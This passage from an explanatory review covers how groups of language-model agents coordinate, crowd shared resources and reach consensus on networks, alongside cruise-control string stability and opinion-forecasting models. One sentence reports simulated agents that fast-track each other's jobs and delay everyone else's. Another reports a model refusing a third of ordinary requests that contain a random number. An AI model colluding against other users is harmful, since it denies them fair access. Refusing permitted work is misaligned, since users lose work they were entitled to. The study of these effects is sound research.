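Agents also crowded together in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026). Sixteen agents run by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, looked for the highest point of a hidden landscape on a 101 by 101 grid. The number of contacts was fixed at three, and each agent saw those contacts' past choices and scores. An agent's first choice was the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so the 16 agents learned no more from their first choices than one would have. Adding an instruction to start at random raised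 the average score by 9.4 points out of 100. The choice among eight networks, with short or long paths between agents, changed it by less than 3 points.

Even after a random start, the agents chose a cell close to a contact's previous choice 86 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people in the original version of the game. By the last round, almost all the agents were in one place. He and colleagues argue that the network stops mattering at that point because contacts have nothing new to report. If so, interaction range may matter only early on in populations that copy heavily.

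### Sharp borders, but not at a common number

Agents in the naming game never learn how many partners they have, so the number of contacts can affect only who meets whom. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the responses measured in the earlier study of word pairs to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks.

The number of contacts mattered most when it was small. With four contacts each, groups based on Qwen QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as groups in which anyone could meet anyone. With 16 contacts they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 there was practically no difference. Raising the number of contacts from 4 to 16 could therefore greatly speed up agreement in such a population, while raising it from 256 to 1,000 would have no noticeable effect.

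A group that agrees slowly can look like one that never agrees if the experiment ends too soon. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance (2026)*, groups of 4 to 100 language-model agents that could message only their direct neighbours reached consensus consistently only if every agent was connected to every other. Passaro and colleagues gave their simulated groups up to 100,000 rounds to agree.

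In a few cases the number of contacts changed the outcome. GPT-4o groups of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he" when anyone could meet anyone, but settled on "he" in 95 per cent of runs when each agent had four contacts. Large Llama 3.1 groups never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. This second effect disappeared when the program reshuffled the contacts before every meeting, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners again rather than on having only four contacts. For most of the other Llama word pairs, the usual pattern of denser networks agreeing faster did not hold, and for three pairs it was reversed.

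The distribution of contacts matters as well as their average number. On a network with hubs, stubborn agents placed at random had to make up a median of 16 per cent of the population, across models and word pairs, to overturn an agreed word. The share needed was 3 per cent when they were placed at the hubs and 35 per cent when they were placed among the least connected agents.

Some of these populations change as abruptly as flocks do, and so does the classic threshold model, which involves no language models. In *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009), increasing the seed by about 10 per cent was typically enough to take it from too small to large enough to set off a total cascade. In a network of 4,500 nodes, a seed of about 215 set off a total cascade perhaps one time in five, so some 20 nodes more or fewer could determine whether one occurred.

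The critical values do not carry over from one case to another, so an operator cannot simply look them up. On a single network, the critical seed ranged from 1.6 per cent to more than 30 per cent, depending on the wording of the post. In a single search task, the critical number of contacts ranged from 10 to 29, depending on the model and on what it reported. The border between milling and parallel travel also moved between two versions of one flocking model, but widening the alignment radius pushed both versions in the same direction, from swarm to mill to parallel group. With language-model agents, even the direction of the effect has to be measured, because the same extra contacts that helped three posts to spread held back the fourth.

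## Agents that share a road or a limited resource

Automated cars are the clearest example of agents that affect one another without exchanging messages, because people already use them every day and, unlike most software agents, they follow distance rules.

### How a slowdown grows along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts the car's speed to keep that gap near a target. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, explain that a line of cars cannot be stable if each keeps a fixed distance in metres. Most systems therefore keep a fixed *time gap*, usually of one or two seconds, so the target distance grows with speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe such a car by the equation

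acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(u − v)

Here s is the gap, v the car's own speed, u the speed of the car ahead, η the gap at standstill and T the time gap. The first term corrects the gap, much as attraction and repulsion do in a flock. The second matches the leader's speed, much as fish match headings. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts. (The full version adds a sensing delay of up to a second.)

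A car that follows this rule returns to its target gap after a disturbance if the car in front keeps a constant speed. In a line of such cars, however, a disturbance can grow if each car slows slightly more than the one in front. Engineers call a line *string stable* if disturbances do not grow from car to car. To check this, they treat the leader's speed changes as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For each frequency, they compute the *gain*, which is the size of the follower's speed swing divided by the leader's. The gain must be at most 1 at every frequency.

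Suppose the leader's speed swings by 4 km/h at a frequency where the gain is 1.1. The first follower's speed then swings by 4.4 km/h and the tenth follower's by 4 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 10.4 km/h. With a gain of 0.9, the tenth follower's speed would swing by only 1.4 km/h.

Whether the gain is slightly above or slightly below 1 matters much only in long lines of cars. After eight cars, a gain of 1.01 makes a speed swing 8 per cent larger, and a gain of 0.99 makes it 8 per cent smaller. After 500 cars, a gain of 1.01 multiplies the swing by 145, unless cars have already come to a standstill, and a gain of 0.99 almost erases it. *NOVA* (2026) describes a realistic car-following law with a gain of 1.0065 for waves that last 90 seconds. Twenty cars enlarge such a wave by 14 per cent, but an engineer testing one follower would have to measure its speed swings to within less than one per cent to detect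 that the gain exceeds 1.

A change in following distance can take a line across this border. For the equation above without its delay, the general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give for string stability becomes

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

so a longer time gap always helps. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* shows such a threshold in simulated cars that also communicate: this 2026 paper found that disturbances grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not above about 0.4 seconds.

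The number of cars that each car responds to also matters. If each car follows the two ahead of it, its gain with respect to each must be at most one half so that their combined influence cannot enlarge a disturbance. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports a test with four vehicles that met this condition.

### What road tests found

Gunter and colleagues tested seven car models from 2018 over more than 1,200 miles in total, with each car following a lead car that changed speed on a schedule. They fitted the equation to each model at its shortest and longest following settings, and all 14 fits were string unstable. With their fitted numbers, the left side of the condition above is between 0.3 and 0.9, while the minimum for stability is 2. One of the sedans had a time gap of 0.82 seconds at its shortest setting. With the same k₁ and k₂,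 it would have needed a gap of about 2.5 seconds to be stable, and a longer one once the delay is included.

They then drove seven of these sedans in a line behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, and the system handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, or by about 23 per cent per car.

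A test of one follower behind one leader revealed this fault. A test of one car on an empty road could not have revealed it, because the car would hold the speed its driver had set. For language models, the equivalent of the two-car test is a response measured in context, with a real neighbour instead of one described in a prompt. The two-car test correctly predicted that the whole line would have the fault, but it underestimated the severity. In a simulation with the fitted equation, the last car slowed only to a little under 34 mph.

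String-unstable cars may amplify only some disturbances, because the gain can exceed 1 at some frequencies and not at others. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that moderately long lines of a string-unstable car could still damp some disturbances.

According to Korbmacher and colleagues, commercial systems had not solved the problem by 2025 because manufacturers choose slow responses for comfort. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted a car-following model to recorded trajectories of automated and human-driven cars. In most of the conditions they examined, automated followers were more prone than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances. The amplification was greater when automated cars followed one another than when human drivers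 separated them, so traffic behavior depends on how automated cars are arranged as well as on their share.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, attribute stop-and-go waves to uniformity among vehicles. A line of 25 human drivers damped disturbances, while a simulated line of identical cruise-control cars turned them into six stop-and-go waves. But the human drivers also followed a different rule, leaving disproportionately large gaps at higher speeds, and the automated line was not tested on a real road. Identical cars with a gain of 0.9 would damp disturbances very well. Human drivers sometimes fail to damp them. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 people driving round a circular track produced a jam without any obstacle.

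### A bar that everyone wants to visit

In a line of cars, each driver responds mainly to the car ahead, but when agents compete for a charging point or a server, each one's success depends on how many others want it at the same time. Economists study this through the *El Farol problem*, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Everyone in a group wants to go to the bar, but nobody enjoys it if more than about 60 per cent of the group turns up, and they decide without consulting one another. A forecast that everyone believes turns out to be wrong. If they all expect a quiet evening, for example, they all go and the bar is packed.

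A simple solution is for each agent to go with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N the number of agents. Average demand then equals capacity, but demand varies from round to round. With four agents and two places, three or four agents still turn up in 31.25 per cent of rounds.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found that language models did worse than this. When four models shared a resource with two places, small models overloaded it in 53.8 per cent of rounds and large ones, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5 per cent. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison by size is not fully controlled, because other settings varied between runs.

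The random benchmark is also stricter than it looks, because the prompt asked agents to maximise their own score. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or staying away when there was not, and lost a point otherwise. If all four agents go with the same probability, going and staying away are equally good for each of them when that probability is about 65 per cent, and they then overload the resource in about 57 per cent of rounds. The small models therefore did about as badly as self-interested agents would be expected to, and the large ones did worse. Prompt wording had a bigger effect than model size. With three agents and one place, overload ranged from 25 per cent when the prompts described every agent as cautious to 89 per cent when they described every agent as optimistic.

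Agents have an easier task when they decide one after another, or when they can see the result and change their minds. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 GPT-4o agents could walk in and out of a simulated bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. Attendance settled slightly above that number in all ten runs. Agents inside chose to stay put 76 per cent of the time when there was room and 42 per cent when it was crowded. This gradual outflow prevented everyone from coming or leaving at once.

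### The ratio of capacity to population

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) argues that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on a single number, the ratio of available places to agents (C/N). The main experiments used seven agents and between one and six places. The agents ran on very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose these to represent programs running on devices without an internet connection.

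Each model receives a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each possible next number. A separate program, which knows the capacity, adds up the probabilities of all numbers that would fit. Call the total x. An agent with disposition p then tries to use the resource with probability

px + (1 − p)(1 − x)

If x is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and goes with probability 0.8, while one with p = 0 does the opposite and goes with probability 0.2.

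Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, agents flip a coin weighted to C/N. The others add learning, different models, both, and finally "tribes", in which additional code groups agents with similar dispositions. When C/N was below about 0.5, the coin flippers overloaded the resource least often. Above about 0.6, the two most elaborate populations almost never overloaded it. The crossover also appeared with 11 and 15 agents. Tribes reduced overload when places were scarce and increased it when they were plentiful. With 15 agents, they lowered it by 11.9 percentage points at a C/N of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

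Johnson explains the crossover by the size of the tribes. Seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, and either group fits when there are four or more places. A simpler explanation requires neither tribes nor language models. The starting dispositions in the elaborate populations are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average one half. If the models agree on x, the average probability of going is therefore also one half, whatever the capacity. The coin flippers, however, receive the correct ratio in advance. The table below compares calculated results for seven agents flipping coins independently in these two ways.

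| Places | Overload if each agent goes with probability C/7 | Overload if each agent goes with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between three and four places, at a ratio of about one half. With one place, Johnson's tribal population overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the 94 per cent in the last column. Most of the crossover could therefore come from the dispositions that Johnson gave the agents. A population disposed to go 30 per cent of the time on average would probably cross over elsewhere.

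The elaborate populations succeed in avoiding overload when places are plentiful, but overload does not measure how many places go unused. Johnson reports that demand in the tribal population stayed around three or four even when there was room for more, so with six places about two or three went unused. When there was only one place, some agents had a "win rate" of 84 per cent, but staying away from an overloaded resource also counts as a win, so they did not necessarily get the place often.

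This experiment varied learning, diversity and grouping but did not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so the title's claim about intelligence goes beyond what it tested. For that comparison, Johnson relies on the earlier study by Mori and Johnson, which had uncontrolled differences.

### A boundary between phases or a gradual change

In the table, overload falls smoothly as places are added. With more agents the change would become steeper, but only if they choose independently. The variance of total demand is

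Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where p is now each agent's probability of going and ρ is the correlation between the choices of any two agents. With 1,000 independent agents and p = ½, demand typically varies by about 16 around its average of 500. A capacity of 450 would then almost always be too small, and 550 almost always enough. If ρ is only 0.1, demand typically varies by about 159, and both capacities are sometimes exceeded and sometimes sufficient, however many agents there are.

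So C/N gives a sharp border only in large populations with nearly independent choices. Even then, the border does not necessarily separate two phases in the sense used for flocks. Agents that go half the time behave the same way on both sides of it, and only the consequences change. Johnson's three population sizes are too small and too close together to show whether the border sharpens.

Groups of different sizes can also have very different outcomes at the same ratio of resource to agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies, first in words and then as code, for games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. In a game about a shared stock, such as a forest, the full stock was always proportional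 to the number of agents. They then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of better-earning users, and scored each group's total earnings from 0 per cent (the worst possible) to 100 per cent (the best). After 2,000 generations, groups of 4 scored 91 per cent and groups of 64 scored 15 per cent.

The rules of the game explain much of this. In each round, a restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock and a greedy one takes all of it. What remains then grows back by an amount that depends on how depleted the stock is. If a fixed fraction c of agents is restrained, the stock S eventually settles at

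S/k = (3c − 2)/c²

The surviving stock is 1 when everyone is restrained and 0.63 when 80 per cent are. It shrinks continuously to zero as the restrained fraction, c, falls to two thirds, and below that fraction the stock dies out. This is therefore a real but gradual transition.

The threshold is the same for all group sizes, but agents have more to gain from crossing it in larger groups. If everyone else always shows restraint, a single greedy agent in a group of 4 earns only about 15 per cent more over 20 rounds than if it also showed restraint, because its greed damages the stock. In a group of 64 it earns about 97 per cent more, so agents have a much stronger incentive to copy greedy strategies. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperative agents, whose high earnings lead others to copy them. The copying rule comes from evolutionary game theory, not from the behaviour of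 real users, and Willis and colleagues present the results as a guide to risks rather than a forecast.

Models differed in how well their agents performed as groups grew. Groups of four Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite agents did well with any mixture of selfish and cooperative strategies. With 64 agents, even groups using only the model's cooperative strategies scored just 50 per cent on the same scale, a drop that an operator who tested only groups of four would not have seen.

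### One sentence that jams a road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found changes that look more like phases. They had 50 agents run by GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. A road used by n of N agents takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent had a record of its own last five trips, and the researchers varied a daily announcement sent to all agents.

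| Announcement | Imbalance | Switching | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.99 | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 0.23 | 0.66 | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded | 0.13 | About 0.7 | 64 minutes |
| The same, plus a warning that many may switch to it | 0.47 | 0.07 | 95 minutes |

Imbalance measures how far each road's share of agents is from one half, and switching is the fraction of agents that change roads from one day to the next. Without the warning, nearly all the agents moved back and forth between the roads together. With it, about 96 per cent stayed on one road and left the other almost empty. Imbalance was high in both cases but switching was high only in the first, so both measures are needed to distinguish them, just as fish schools require both polarisation and rotation.

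In the second state, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from about 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched roads. The agents kept avoiding the empty road, and most of the reasons they gave were that others would crowd it. All ten populations were still jammed after 100 rounds.

The jam cleared after the researchers replaced the warning with travel times, whereas a second stable state might have persisted. Nearly all the agents immediately switched to the empty road and crowded it, but average trips fell to between 67 and 74 minutes within the next 20 rounds. There was also no critical number of warned agents at which the population abruptly shifted into a jam. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when everyone received travel times. It took 65 minutes when five agents received the warning instead, and 69, 80 and 95 minutes when 10, 15 and 20 did. Warning a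 few agents helped because travel times alone drew too many agents to the emptier road.

The warning had a smaller effect in the same direction on other models, adding about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini no longer jammed one road persistently. But the newer GPT-6 Luna persistently jammed one road at its default reasoning setting, even without the warning, so more reasoning does not reliably prevent the problem.

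Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes per trip, both with the travel times and with the warning. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips 80, a difference that the overall average of 71 doesn't show. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes unequal access in a simulated competition for cheap computing time, where two agents could fast-track each other's jobs and delay everyone else's.

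### Idle servers beside crowded ones

The same three researchers later found groups that left capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server B could complete two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, with room for six jobs. But the status report that all the agents saw was two rounds old and still listed Server A as unavailable.

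Some capacity went unused because the agents did not look for it. In a controlled version, agents running on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 had so far used only B. Given the basic instructions or a reminder of them, the agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions. Adding 69 words on how A might recover, together with a more detailed status report, raised the share choosing A to 58 per cent for Luna and 99 per cent for Haiku.

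Sharing good news created the opposite problem. With nine jobs left and one round to go, the researchers showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the group completes

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. Seven agents on A and two on B would complete eight. If all nine choose A, they complete six, and B stands idle. Agents that each chose A independently with probability 0.74 would complete 7.40 on average. None of the five models reached that figure. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many to B and completed 4.88.

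There were eight places for nine jobs, a ratio of 0.89, which Johnson's scheme would class as abundant. Total capacity is a poor guide here because the agents crowded one part of it. Ezaki and colleagues calculate what such crowding costs. If n jobs remain for h rounds and the servers can complete a and b jobs per round, sending everything to A loses

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}

jobs. With nine jobs, one round, and capacities of six and two, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs it is zero, and with a second round it is also zero, because A can then handle all nine. Haiku groups matched these predictions exactly. Unanimity among agents is therefore harmless until demand exceeds what their chosen server can process in time.

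### Same model or same information

Each group in the road and server experiments ran on a single model, but sharing a model was not enough to cause crowding. GPT-5.4 mini populations stayed close to balance when the announcement only named the less crowded road. A shared model makes agents respond similarly to the same information, and whether that does harm depends on how they respond.

Ezaki and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of the information by adding an unexplained random number to each prompt. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same prompts overall, but grouped them differently. GPT-6.1 Sol groups completed 5.12 jobs with a common number and 7.25 with different ones, although about the same share of agents chose A in both conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite groups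 improved from 5.50 to 7.25. Agents running the same model can therefore spread out if their information differs.

This remedy does not work for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents ignored the numbers and all chose A, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule assigning each agent to a server by its number worked for both Haiku and Sol, raising completions to 7.46. The remaining loss occurred because the numbers sometimes, by chance, sent too many agents to one server.

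It is not yet known how much mixing models would help, because neither experiment put different models in the same group. Johnson did combine models, but compared them with coin flippers that had been given the right ratio. People in the road game differed from one another much more than the agents did. Some consistently took the road that had been less crowded and others consistently avoided it, which may be why their groups stayed balanced. Different models could still all avoid the less crowded road and jam the other one, so an operator would need to measure how each model responds to the same announcement to see whether mixing them would keep a group balanced.

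## Forecasting a group from tests of its members

Measuring how a model responds to an announcement is useful only if a group's behaviour follows from its members' responses, and researchers seem to disagree about whether it does. Quadir, announcing the word-pair study, said that tests of single agents could not reveal group outcomes, but Baumann and Starnini used such tests to forecast whole cascades.

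### Why both claims can be true

The two claims are about different tests. Quadir's holds for isolated tests, which leave open how an agent behaves once it has neighbours.

Baumann and Starnini also test one agent at a time, but they tell it what its neighbours are doing. Their f(m, k) covers every situation an agent can meet in their simulation. Whether anyone can measure enough situations for more complex agents is still in dispute.

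### When the calculation has to work

Suppose that each agent draws its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on its prompt, and that the draws are independent. If someone has measured those probabilities for every possible prompt, a simulation can replace each language model with a lookup table. In the first round, the real and simulated agents face the same prompts, so every combination of actions has the same probability in both populations. Those actions determine the prompts for the second round, so the probabilities also match in that round and all later ones. Every possible history, including a sudden takeover, is therefore exactly as likely in the simulation as in reality.

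The argument fails if agents share something that the measurement leaves out. If ten agents read the same very persuasive message, they will tend to change their minds together, but their decisions are counted as independent when the table records only how many contacts agree.

It also fails if the agent's response depends on something the measurement held fixed, such as its memory or persona. Varying these as well multiplies the number of queries. An agent with ten contacts can see anywhere from zero to ten of them sharing, which makes 11 situations. With five possible personas and 20 possible memories, there are 1,100 situations, and testing each one 200 times takes 220,000 queries. If contacts send each other free text, no list of situations is complete.

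### When one average agent is enough

Researchers usually can't get a full table, so they look for shortcuts. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaces each language model with a small formula with 2 to 12 fitted numbers, and finds that whether a single average agent can represent the whole population depends on the interaction range.

If all agents see the same information, such as an inflation rate or a list of trending posts, the average agent is a good substitute for the group. The only remaining error comes from chance, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of agents N grows. If agents see different neighbourhoods, the error can persist however large the population is. Suppose agents share a post once more than half of their contacts have. In half of the neighbourhoods 10 per cent have shared it, and in the other half 70 per cent have. Half of the agents will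 share it, but the average agent sees 40 per cent and does not share the post, so the forecast is that nobody will.

This error arises because the response is not a straight line. Itkin fitted response curves to the decisions of a DeepSeek model that played households in a simulated economy, then gave each household its own distorted reading of that economy. The spending response was almost a straight line, so by Itkin's formula the spending forecast would keep improving up to about 25,000 households. The response for whether to work levelled off at the extremes, and its forecast stopped improving at about 29 households.

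### Groups with friendly and unfriendly ties

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to forecast groups that exchange free text. They ran more than 10,000 communities of agents, nearly all with 32 members, on four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The communities discussed 40 mathematics problems with two possible answers and 20 political statements. Each agent had the profile of a different person for the political statements and the worked solution to a different problem for the mathematics.

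In each of eight rounds, an agent read its contacts' latest messages, voted five times on the question without reasoning first, and sent out a two-sentence message giving its position and one reason. It kept no memory of earlier rounds. Agents in the random networks had 3.5 contacts on average. El and colleagues had selected the questions on which repeated answers varied most, so the agents were probably easier to sway than they would be on typical questions.

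Every tie was either friendly or unfriendly. The prompt presented messages from friendly contacts as coming from sources the agent tends to agree with, and the rest as coming from sources it tends to disagree with. Such ties resemble attraction and repulsion, but in the zonal model the same neighbour repels a fish when it is close and attracts it when it is far away. Here the experimenters fixed the sign of each tie before the run, and it did not change with the distance between the two agents' opinions.

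El and colleagues describe a group with two order parameters, *net opinion* and *conviction*. An agent's opinion is the average of its five votes, so it is +1 or −1 if the votes are unanimous and +0.2 or −0.2 if they split three to two. Net opinion is the average of all the agents' opinions, and conviction is the average of the squared opinions. If half the agents are at +1 and half at −1, net opinion is 0 and conviction is 1, and the group is split into camps. If half are at +0.2 and half at −0.2, net opinion is still 0 but conviction is only 0.04, which they call indifference. In a consensus, both are large in magnitude.

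Conviction rose with discussion for all four models and both kinds of question. On the mathematics problems, majorities switched from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. On the political statements, groups run by three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of Gemma groups with a right-leaning majority grew from 75 to 96 per cent.

The three regimes are relative labels. El and colleagues set the cut-offs separately for each model and type of question so that each regime would contain about a third of the observations. For Gemma on mathematics, a group counts as a consensus only if its net opinion exceeds 0.994. If 31 agents cast all five votes for one answer and the last agent casts four of its five for the same answer, net opinion is 0.9875, and the group counts as split into camps. Nobody has measured borders between the regimes the way Couzin and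 colleagues did for swarms and mills.

### The fitted rule and its accuracy

El and colleagues then fitted a rule to the recorded changes of opinion. In a slightly rearranged form, the probability that an agent supports +1 in the next round is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = aF + bU + g

Here F is the sum of the friendly contacts' current opinions, each counted as +1 or −1, and U is the same sum for the unfriendly contacts. The number g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. This is a version of the Ising model of magnets, in which each atom responds to particular neighbours, unlike in the Curie-Weiss model.

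Suppose a = 2, b = 0.4 and the agent has no leaning. If one friendly contact supports +1 and two unfriendly contacts oppose it, then x = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the agent has a 77 per cent probability of supporting +1.

Unfriendly contacts repel an agent only if b is negative. Across the four models and two kinds of question, a was between 0.99 and 3.03, but b was clearly negative in only one of the eight cases (−0.47, for GPT-4o-mini on political statements). It was practically zero in another and positive in six, so in most cases agents moved slightly towards the contacts they supposedly tended to disagree with. El and colleagues argue that unfriendly ties are too weak to hold two camps apart, which would explain why consensus was so common. Their results are therefore a poor guide to groups whose members strongly repel each other.

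El and colleagues fitted the rule on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a forecast that nothing changes would score well on ordinary accuracy. To prevent this, they sorted decisions by whether the agent changed its mind and by which answer it ended up with, then averaged the accuracy over the four groups. The table gives the mean of these scores over all models and both kinds of question, on random networks that were not used for fitting.

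| What the forecast uses | Next round, from the current one | All eight rounds, from the first opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it assumes no change | 50% | 60% |
| Own leaning | 51% | 51% |
| Own leaning and the group's average opinion | 65% | 61% |
| Own leaning and contacts, with b = −a | 60% | 56% |
| Own leaning and contacts, with a and b fitted separately | 81% | 68% |

The rule with separate weights beats the assumption of no change by 31 points for the next round, but by only 8 over a whole run, where each forecast builds on earlier ones. By ordinary accuracy over whole runs, at least one simpler forecast beat the rule in six of the eight combinations of model and question type. The balanced score is a fairer test of a rule meant to predict changes, but an operator who only wants to know where most agents will stand often wouldn't need the rule.

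The rule also worked for a mixed group of 64 agents, half run by GPT-5.6 Sol and half by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It scored 82 per cent when forecasting the next round on political statements and 80 per cent on mathematics. But over whole runs on mathematics, the forecast from the group's average opinion scored 71 per cent against the rule's 67.

El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, question and network. The four runs often ended differently, so even a perfect rule could not have predicted every run. They therefore also sorted runs into five types, such as a majority that lasts or one that changes sides, and compared the share of each type with its share in runs generated from the fitted rule. On average, the generated shares were off by about 3 percentage points on mathematics and 5 on political statements. An operator could use such a forecast to estimate how often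 groups change sides, but not to tell whether a particular group will.

The rule comes from recordings of whole groups, so its success does not yet show that testing single agents in advance would have been enough to forecast the group. In principle, an experimenter could collect the same kind of data by showing one agent invented messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts.

### Better forecasts of agents, worse forecasts of groups

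El and colleagues published their recordings. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 of the runs after discarding 145 with faulty records. Itkin compared rules that took different information as input and scored each in two ways.

The score for single agents is *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the rule gave to what the agent did. A 90 per cent forecast that comes true gets a penalty of 0.11, and a 50 per cent forecast gets 0.69. To score a rule on groups, Itkin started from the agents' first opinions and used the rule to generate all eight rounds. The error is the average gap between the real and simulated net opinion, this time with each agent counted simply as +1 or −1.

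Adding the contacts' opinions lowered log loss in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test setting. It also reduced the group error on new questions by an average of 0.03. When the new questions were combined with an unfamiliar type of network, the average reduction was 0.02, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The reduction became clearer when Itkin added information about personas and questions. Some errors remained large. For Qwen on mathematics, the group error was about 0.49, which corresponds to misjudging the share of agents supporting an answer by roughly 25 percentage points.

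The two scores can even move in opposite directions, as they did for Llama on political statements in unfamiliar networks.

| Information available to the rule | Log loss per decision | Group error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own current and first opinions, and the round | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The same, plus the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The same, plus the contacts' number and opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |
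| The same, plus opinions from the two previous rounds | 0.127 | 0.488 |

Itkin singled out this case because the rule that was worst at predicting single agents was by far the best at predicting the group. In 14 of the 16 combinations, adding the contacts' opinions to the group average improved both scores at least slightly.

An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. In recordings of a real group, 60 per cent of agents favour a proposal in every round. Rule A gives each agent a 55 per cent chance of being in favour, whatever the others think. Rule B gives each agent a 61 per cent chance when support is at 60 per cent, and 1.5 points more for every further point of support. Against the recordings, rule B is off by one point and rule A by five. But when rule B is run on its own output, support rises from 60 per cent to 61, 62.5 and 64.75, and passes 80 in the sixth round. Under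 rule A, it stays at 55. The recordings contain no round with 65 per cent support, so testing against them could not show that rule B overreacts at that level.

A bound in Itkin's earlier paper covers the general case. If a rule is off by at most ε in each round and multiplies any existing error by at most L, its error after T rounds is at most

ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

For rule B, ε is one point and L is 1.5, which gives 20.8 points after six rounds. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the run. L is above 1 when a group is moving away from an unstable state, such as the one that separates two lasting states on the map of β and h. Good scores on single agents are therefore the least reliable guide to a group's behavior when the group could move toward either lasting state.

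Measuring an agent's responses in context has an advantage over fitting a rule to recordings, because an experimenter can describe a 65 or 90 per cent majority to the agent even if no group has ever had one.

### Errors that add up over agents and rounds

Itkin also splits the error of a group forecast into parts. The split uses a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* D. To compute it, one divides the real probability of each outcome by the forecast probability, takes the logarithm, and averages over what really happens. D is zero only if the forecast probabilities are exactly right. For the whole history of a group whose starting opinions are known,

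D(history) = sum over rounds of the average of [C + D(agent 1) + … + D(agent N)]

Each D(agent) is the error in predicting one agent's next opinion, given everything recorded so far. C is the *total correlation*, which measures how far the agents' decisions in that round are from being independent.

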